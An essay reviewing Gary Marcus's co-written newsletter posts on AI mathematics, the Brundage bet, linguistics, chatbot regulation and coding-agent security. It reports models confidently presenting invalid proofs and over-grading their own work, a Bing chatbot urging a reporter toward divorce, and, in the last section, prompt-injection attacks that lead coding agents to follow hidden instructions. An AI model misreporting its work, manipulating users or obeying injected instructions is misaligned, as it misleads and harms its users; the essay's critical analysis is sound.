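Davis and Marcus cared more about what the notation left out. Six of the 50 problems needed concepts that it lacked, such as three-dimensional geometry. The system failed on only two of the other 44, so most of its failures came from its notation rather than its reasoning. Many basic geometric ideas also never appear in the IMO, and the post gives six easy problems that the notation cannot express. This is a fair objection to the headline "This AI Just Figured Out Geometry", but the gaps are hardly a fault in a system that DeepMind built for one contest.

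The authors went further, predicting that even the best general AI combined with AlphaGeometry2 would be much worse at geometry than a talented high school student. Five months later, that was no longer true, at least in competition.

Translation into formal notation is harder still in professional mathematics, where authors leave a lot unsaid. Davis and Marcus mentioned an "ongoing bet" with Christian Szegedy, then at the AI company xAI, about when machines would fully automate this translation. They did not give the terms in the post.

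### The USAMO and the demand to admit defeat

The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) took place on March 19 and 20. Within hours, a team from the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and ETH Zurich gave its six problems to leading models, before the questions could have entered any training data. Former national IMO team members and other experienced contestants graded the proofs. In the first results, none of the six models tested, including OpenAI's o1-pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, scored above 5%.

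In *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated*, Davis and Marcus (2025) called the results "dismal" but noted that many professional mathematicians find these problems hard too. They were more worried that the models had presented every solution as correct. Contestants usually know when they are stuck, but each model produced a confident proof with a gap or an outright error. Davis and Marcus pointed out that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry2 can fail to find a proof but can't output an invalid one. They thought it was more important for LLMs to output "I give up" when they couldn't solve a problem than to solve more problems.

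Lucas Nestler, an AI researcher, accused the team of faking its results and posted a proof of problem 2 by OpenAI's o3. Davis and Marcus showed that this proof was also invalid. Nestler had trusted a plausible answer without checking it carefully, a danger Davis and Marcus had described.

Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, made the more serious objection that better prompts might have produced better proofs. Davis and Marcus granted, as they had in 2020, that prompts often help, but said that anyone who claimed so here had to show it. They pointed out that the companies had already designed these models to reason carefully, that most users are not experts in prompting, and that a contestant does not need coaxing to think hard.

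Some evidence for Bryan's view appeared within months. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13 out of 42 points on the 2025 IMO in a test called MathArena. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang got the same model to solve five of the six problems by using careful prompts and a multi-step procedure. They had included hints for two of the five, but the other three alone are worth 21 points. Davis and Marcus reported this result themselves at the end of their July post and praised the work's transparency.

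The USAMO scores rose too. In the later version of *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3 points out of 42, or about 25%, and a May update of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 reached 12.6, or 30%. In both cases the graders knew they were judging newer models. DeepSeek's update came out after the problems were public, so they may have leaked into its training data, but Petrov and colleagues list Gemini 2.5 Pro as available before then.

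The study also gives reasons for the false confidence. Companies often train reasoning models by rewarding a correct final answer, which the model must put in a box. One problem asked for all the numbers with a certain property. The model QwQ correctly worked out that they were the even numbers, then boxed just the number 2. Models were also poor at judging proofs. o3-mini gave its own solutions 19.5 points out of 42, even with a marking scheme and a correct solution to consult, while human graders had given them 0.9. However, in two of its four attempts at problem 2, the problem over which Nestler had embarrassed himself, o3 wrote that it could not produce a rigorous solution. Davis and Marcus had asked for this behavior, though two attempts are very few.

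### Two gold medals and problem 6

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a score of 35 out of 42 on that year's IMO, enough for a gold medal. Both systems got full marks on the first five problems and none on the sixth. A year earlier DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry2 had together scored 28, but people translated the problems for them and they took more time than the rules allow. DeepMind's new system, a version of Gemini Deep Think, took the exam under the same conditions as the students.

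Davis and Marcus (2025), in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, called the results "awfully impressive". Davis himself had placed sixth in the USAMO as a high school junior. They mocked an OpenAI researcher for comparing the result to the moon landing, since it amounted to tying for 27th place in a school contest.

Their medal figures are inconsistent. They write that 72 contestants won gold, but also that 26 beat the machines and 45 tied with them, which adds up to 71. Elsewhere they refer to the "top 67" students, which matches the official number of gold medals. If 26 students did score higher, then 41 tied with the machines. These discrepancies don't affect the ranking of 27th.

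Neither company had explained how its system worked, so Davis and Marcus saw little reason to assume the methods would carry over to other problems. OpenAI had also run the exam itself and hired its own graders, while IMO officials had supervised and graded DeepMind's attempt. The mathematician Terence Tao said he would not comment on any self-reported result whose methodology the company had not disclosed in advance.

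Davis and Marcus also compared the proofs. On problem 2, a geometry problem, DeepMind's system gave a proof in the style of Euclid, while OpenAI's converted the problem into more than 300 lines of algebra. OpenAI's proofs were also full of reassurances, like those a nervous speaker might mutter. Davis and Marcus took this as a strong sign that the system was not a standard LLM, though style is weak evidence for that conclusion.

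The sixth problem, which only six of the 630 students solved, mattered most for their April demand. They asked whether the systems had given up on it, made some progress, or invented a nonsensical answer. A system could score zero by admitting it had no solution or by confidently presenting a false proof, so the scores alone could not show whether models had become better at admitting defeat.

### "Pure fantasy"

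Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had forecast that AI-based "world-class mathematicians" would arrive within a year. In the same post, Davis and Marcus called this "pure fantasy". They argued that skill at contests is only a small part of research, and that an AI system had proved just one theorem of even middling importance on its own, the Robbins conjecture in 1996.

Schmidt had called this outcome "likely" on the podcast Moonshots (2025). He reasoned that mathematics has a simpler language than human speech and that a system can practice it without data from the physical world, so progress depends mainly on electricity. The hosts recorded the episode on June 5, 2025, and released it on July 17. His one-year deadline was therefore June 5, 2026, or July 17 at the latest.

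For most of that year Davis and Marcus looked right. In an early 2026 interview with the research group Epoch AI, the mathematician Daniel Litt discussed whether AI might settle "mildly interesting" conjectures within the next year. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026) found no single "world-beating breakthrough", though some results were good enough for professional journals.

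Then, on May 20, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and believed the number grows barely faster than n. The model found arrangements with about n^(1+ε) pairs for a fixed ε above zero, and the mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that ε can be 0.014114. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) treats the result as historically significant. The announcement came 16 days before Schmidt's stricter deadline.

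Larger results followed quickly. Fortune (2026) reported on July 21 that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had used Claude Fable 5 to settle the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial map has an inverse. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. In October it released 377 results, most of which had needed only one prompt. On November 20 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, again using Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of one function, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

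On June 5 Schmidt could point to only one major theorem, which was little evidence that AI had become a world-class mathematician. By December the only reasonable complaint about his forecast was that it had been a few months early. Davis and Marcus had good reason to doubt that contest medals guarantee research ability, but "pure fantasy" was a much stronger claim, and it was wrong. They had relied on AI's record of proving almost nothing important so far, which was weak evidence about systems that had only just appeared.

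### Marcus's response

Marcus has responded to the 2026 results in his own posts. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, published the day after the unit distance announcement, he called the result "clearly impressive" but complained that OpenAI had given "a numerator but not a denominator", because it had not said how many attempts had failed. The complaint has some support in OpenAI's own statement that it had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems. The post includes an email from the computer scientist Cal Newport, who explained that mathematicians had picked the counterexample out of a long transcript and rewritten it as a shorter proof.

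Marcus therefore classed the proof as AI-assisted. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) replied that OpenAI's announcement and the mathematicians' paper indicate that AI generated it, though the blog's author found the question hard.

When OpenAI released its 377 results, Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, again asked for the failure rate and the method. He wrote that the model might be a step toward AGI or just a clever use of synthetic data and Lean, a formal proof checker. He was more admiring of the Riemann proof, which he called "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), but he stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months and that current AI could not have done it alone. He compared the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 but did not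 lead to much outside chess.

However, months of expert guidance were not typical of the year's results, since a single prompt was enough for most of OpenAI's 377. The comparison with Deep Blue, which played only one game, also leaves out the range of problems AI had solved by then, including ones in geometry, fluid equations and number theory.

Aaronson (2026), Davis's co-author from 2023, complained in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* of a "neverending shell game" in which skeptics say they will reconsider only when AI does the next thing. Marcus is open to this charge on mathematics. He has been more consistent on generality, since he and Davis had asked in July 2025 whether these methods would work outside mathematics, and proving theorems doesn't show whether they do.

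### Do the results favor neurosymbolic AI?

Marcus counts the Riemann proof as support for combining neural networks with symbolic tools. Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people built over many years. The proof runs to about 17 million lines. Williams (2026) estimates in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is more than all the Lean code humans have ever written. Independent mathematicians verified the proof in a day with several checkers. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so nobody could have done this by reading.

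Other results fit his view less well. OpenAI describes the model behind the unit distance proof as general-purpose, neither trained specifically for mathematics nor "scaffolded to search through proof strategies", in a statement quoted in Logic Matters' *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs*. DeepMind had moved in the same direction a year earlier. Its hybrid system won silver in 2024, and the system that won gold in 2025 read the problems in English and wrote its proofs in prose. Companies disclose too little to rule out symbolic tools in training, but the evidence so far suggests that a language model can find important proofs without a symbolic engine like AlphaGeometry2's deriving each step.

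Formal checking has done better than the rest of the neurosymbolic program. It deals with the problem that worried Davis and Marcus in April 2025, since a checker rejects a flawed proof however confident the model is. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from a meeting of 32 mathematicians in October, recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice. But a checker can't verify that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. According to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), this was the first of four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard raised shortly before the Riemann announcement. The Lean community confirmed that Alpöge's code proves mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.

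A checker also does not explain anything. In July 2025, Davis and Marcus wrote of OpenAI's 300 lines of algebra that a correct answer "is not the same thing as a good answer". Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, reports that mathematicians got little out of the Navier–Stokes solution. Aaronson expects extracting the ideas from the Riemann proof to take years.

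## Other co-authors and guest writers, 2022 to 2026

Davis also contributed to a post that Marcus wrote with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI in October 2024 and expected rapid progress in AI. The post, published on December 30, 2024, set out a bet between them. Davis had framed one of the bet's ten tasks, which was to convert mathematical proofs into a form that software can check.

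Marcus has shared a byline with at least four other people: the linguist Elliot Murphy in 2022, the Canadian politician Michelle Rempel Garner and the AI researcher Sasha Luccioni in 2023, and the security researcher Nathan Hamiel in 2025. Substack labels Hamiel's piece a guest post, but in it Marcus calls him a co-author. In early 2023 Marcus also published a lightly edited written conversation with the software engineer Grady Booch. By the autumn of 2026 he was mostly writing alone. The newsletter's front page, *Marcus on AI*, lists 12 posts from October 14 to about November 10, all under his name only and most about markets and companies. Fortune's *Gary Marcus* page lists a May 2026 policy article with Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Stephen Henriques, but it ran in the magazine, not the newsletter.

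### The bet with Miles Brundage

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (2024), Marcus and Brundage bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

Brundage gains $2,000 if AI manages eight tasks and loses $20,000 if it doesn't, so he breaks even on average if the chance of success is 10/11, or about 91%. Marcus gains on average if the chance that AI falls short is above about 9%, so his acceptance of the bet shows very little about how confident he is. Marcus and Brundage say in a note that the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence, not a lack of confidence on Marcus's part.

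Both men also pledged to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charities. The break-even point stays the same if what each man values is choosing where the money goes. On the prediction site Metaculus, 54 forecasters gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning, far below the 91% he needs to break even (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*).

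A panel of judges acceptable to both sides will decide. The judges should ask whether each task is technically feasible at a modest cost, with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work as a guide. This helps Brundage, because a task can count even if nobody has built a system for it. Ten completely separate systems, one for each task, would not be enough, though some tailoring is allowed. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. They agreed that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality, the G in AGI.

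### Where the ten tasks stand

| | Task | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch a new mainstream movie, follow its twists, know when to laugh, answer questions about the characters, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions | Hard to judge |
| 2 | Read new mainstream novels and reliably answer questions about plot, character and motivation | Probably met |
| 3 | Write biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without obvious hallucinations | Hard to judge |
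| 4 | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Hard to judge |
| 5 | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases | Hard to judge |
| 6 | Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by working with a non-expert | Not met, if "bug-free" is literal |
| 7 | Write Pulitzer-caliber fiction and nonfiction books with little or no human involvement | Not shown |
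| 8 | Write Oscar-caliber screenplays with little or no human involvement | Not shown |
| 9 | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries with little or no human involvement | Arguable |
| 10 | Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can verify | Close |

Marcus and Brundage expected the list to include four tasks that ordinary adults could do, two that required experts and four at the limits of what the most proficient people could do. Even if AI does everything in the first six rows, Brundage still needs two of the last four to win. One reader commented that tasks 7 to 9 go well beyond what AGI should require and that Marcus had probably got a good deal.

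The proof task is Brundage's best chance among those four. It originally covered "arbitrary" proofs, but the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns and worked out an easier version with Davis. The proofs may now rely only on theorems and definitions that are already in formal libraries, or that can be connected to them in a limited number of extra pages. The system must then convert 20 papers from different areas and get all 20 right. The 17-million-line Riemann proof shows that AI can write formal mathematics at enormous scale, but it was a single project led by an expert. A perfect score is also hard to achieve. A system with a 95% chance on each paper, independent of the others, would pass only 36% of the time.

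The strongest candidates for task 9 also come from mathematics, which has no Nobel Prize, so the judges would first have to decide whether a theorem counts as a scientific discovery. Alpöge guided the Riemann work for months, which doesn't seem to fit "little or no human involvement". The Navier–Stokes solution is difficult enough, but mathematicians learned little from it at first, which counts against calling it paradigm-shifting.

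Length is no longer the main obstacle for AI agents writing code. They have written a web browser and a C compiler from precise specifications, though not perfectly. According to the AI news site The Decoder, the programmer George Hotz spent six months testing models and tools and found that they produce prototypes quickly but get the fine details wrong, though this is one programmer's experience. If the judges read "bug-free" literally, however, most human programmers would fail the task too.

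For the easier tasks, it is hard to decide what counts as reliable. The bet does not specify, for example, how many briefs a judge should read before concluding that a system doesn't invent cases. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of forecasts, judged that by the end of 2025 AI could perhaps already pass the reading task. For video games, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) includes a forecast of an 80% chance that by the end of the year AI would play Pokémon or something similarly difficult at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, with no special training. The bet requires more, because it covers almost any new game, whereas players have been publishing guides to Pokémon for decades.

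Whether the books and screenplays qualify depends on the judges' taste. The screenwriter Paul Schrader said in 2025 that the first AI feature film was only two years away, but that film might not have an Oscar-caliber script.

If the judges are generous about the first six tasks and the proofs, Brundage has seven and needs one more. That could happen in a year, particularly if they accept a mathematical result as a discovery, but it doesn't look 91% likely.

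Neither Brundage nor Marcus seems to have changed his view much. In 2025 Brundage expected, "very roughly", something "pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027. Marcus correctly forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. In December 2026 he told a technology summit in Dubai that AGI would not arrive in 2027 because current systems lack reliability and deep understanding, the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı reported in *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*.

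### Grady Booch on the distance to AGI

Booch, a Fellow at IBM, helped develop the Unified Modeling Language, a standard notation for software designs. In the conversation that Marcus published as *AGI will not happen in your lifetime*, Booch expected AGI to take a few generations. Marcus was more optimistic and thought it quite possible before the end of the century.

Marcus argued that scientists can make rapid progress once they abandon a wrong idea. Biologists long believed that genes were made of protein. After Oswald Avery identified DNA as the genetic material in 1944, they needed less than 40 years to find its structure, crack the genetic code and learn to copy DNA in the laboratory. Marcus said he would still win if AI needed seven more discoveries and researchers made one every decade.

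Booch replied that researchers had repeatedly thought they had the right architecture and had always found more to do. He expected progress on reasoning, learning and memory, but said nobody knew how to assemble the parts into a whole mind. He also said that evolution took about 300 million years to go from the first neurons to people. That is a poor guide to how long engineers will need, since evolution was not trying to build a mind. His point about assembling the parts is stronger, and Marcus and Davis discuss it much less in their posts because they mostly test one ability at a time.

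Both men assumed that LLMs were nowhere near AGI, so the progress of LLMs since then tests their shared premise more than their disagreement. They bet a pizza on software that could apply its skills in a completely different domain, such as operating a shipyard crane, shopping in New York or cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. The later bet with Brundage excluded physical tasks of this sort. Booch has since become enthusiastic about what AI means for programmers. In a 2026 episode from The Pragmatic Engineer, a software newsletter, he described a third golden age of software engineering in which engineers would still be needed.

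### Elliot Murphy on language

*Three ideas from linguistics that everyone in AI should know* (2022), by Marcus and Murphy, argues that fluent systems make things up because they lack three things. The first is reference, the connection between words and things in the world. The second is a cognitive model, a lasting picture of who and what is present that a listener updates as a conversation goes on. The third is compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a whole depends on its parts and their arrangement, which is why "the cat is on the mat" differs in meaning from "the mat is on the cat".

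When OpenAI asked InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model's answer was that some experts believe doing so helps the brain come out of its altered state. According to Marcus and Murphy, the system had no model of what experts believe. Davis and Marcus usually ask what a person would conclude from a story, and Murphy draws on linguistics to add an account of what understanding a sentence requires.

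To test this, the two ran experiments with Evelina Leivada, who did not sign the post. They gave sentences to DALL-E Mini, a text-to-image program. For "the bowl has more cucumbers than tomatoes", it typically drew only cucumbers. For "The man is eating a sandwich and the woman an apple", it often put the apple in the man's mouth. A picture shows how a system has interpreted a sentence, whereas GPT-3 only produces more text. But DALL-E Mini may have failed because it was bad at drawing, so the results are weak evidence about language models.

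The post's claims about action have held up worst. Marcus and Murphy contrasted LLMs with Siri, which turns "play the next song" into an operation on a playlist, and said LLMs had a "complete inability" to infer explicit meanings and act on them. Agents built on LLMs now do this routinely, though Marcus and Murphy had acknowledged that an LLM could be one component of such a system.

Some researchers reject the wider skepticism. *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025) argues that the models learn nontrivial aspects of linguistic structure, but it doesn't treat traditional linguistics as useless. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) traces today's doubts to earlier criticism of neural networks, including Marcus's, and points out that no purely symbolic system has matched the models' coherent, natural language. Both papers reply well on structure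 but have less force on reference, since Marcus and Murphy had already granted that GPT's prose was well formed.

### Chatbots as people, and a pause

Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, wrote with Marcus about users' mistakes rather than the models'. *Stop Treating AI Models Like People* (2023) warned against "overattribution", or crediting a machine with a mental life it does not have. People had done this with ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what they typed. Luccioni and Marcus noted that a chatbot might claim to understand language in one answer and deny it in the next, so there was no point in asking it about itself.

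They worried about fraud, bad medical advice and unhealthy attachments. They cited a man who killed himself after treating a chatbot as something between a lover and a therapist. His widow believed the exchanges had played an important role, though the authors acknowledged that causality is hard to establish. They proposed public education, tools for detecting machine-written text, and limits on where companies may use the models.

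A vulnerable person can be harmed by trusting an unreliable adviser whether or not the adviser has beliefs, so the case for caution doesn't depend on settling what goes on inside a model. In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), two lawyers at the privacy group EPIC, renewed the complaint and added that humanlike language lets big technology companies control the debate over regulation.

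Two months before Luccioni's post, Marcus and Rempel Garner, a legislator, published *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?* (2023). Microsoft had just released a Bing chatbot that declared its love for a reporter and tried to push him toward a divorce. Marcus and Rempel Garner proposed that governments pause large-scale releases until they had a framework for safety, while letting controlled research continue. They modeled this on drug regulation, in which a company starts with small trials and must produce evidence before it can expand them.

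The proposal is more specific than the warnings in the posts with Davis, but it leaves out what evidence a chatbot would need to pass. A drug trial usually tests a treatment for a particular condition, while people use chatbots for almost anything. The authors also wrote that most governments were not nimble or knowledgeable enough to keep up with AI, a serious problem for a plan that relies on them to judge it. One commenter objected that no agency could understand such systems well enough to legislate, let alone enforce a shared ethical standard.

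### Nathan Hamiel on coding agents

Hamiel added evidence from attacks on working products. A coding agent reads material from many sources and may also have permission to run commands and change files. Marcus and Hamiel (2025) explained in *LLMs + Coding Agents = Security Nightmare* that an attacker can hide instructions in this material, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. Both had attended Black Hat, a security conference, where Nvidia researchers demonstrated many variations of this attack. Marcus and Hamiel doubted that any number of patches would stop them all.

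Hamiel and a colleague, Nils Amiet, had broken into a popular AI tool for reviewing code and gained the ability to read and change more than a million code repositories. They warned the company, which fixed the flaw, but some other companies never answered their reports. The attack is far more persuasive than a list of wrong answers because it shows how much damage a real attacker could have done. However, it exploited conventional software that the product ran with broad permissions, not the language model's failure to understand something. It is therefore better evidence for Hamiel's advice to restrict what these tools can access than for Marcus's argument that the trouble comes from how LLMs work.
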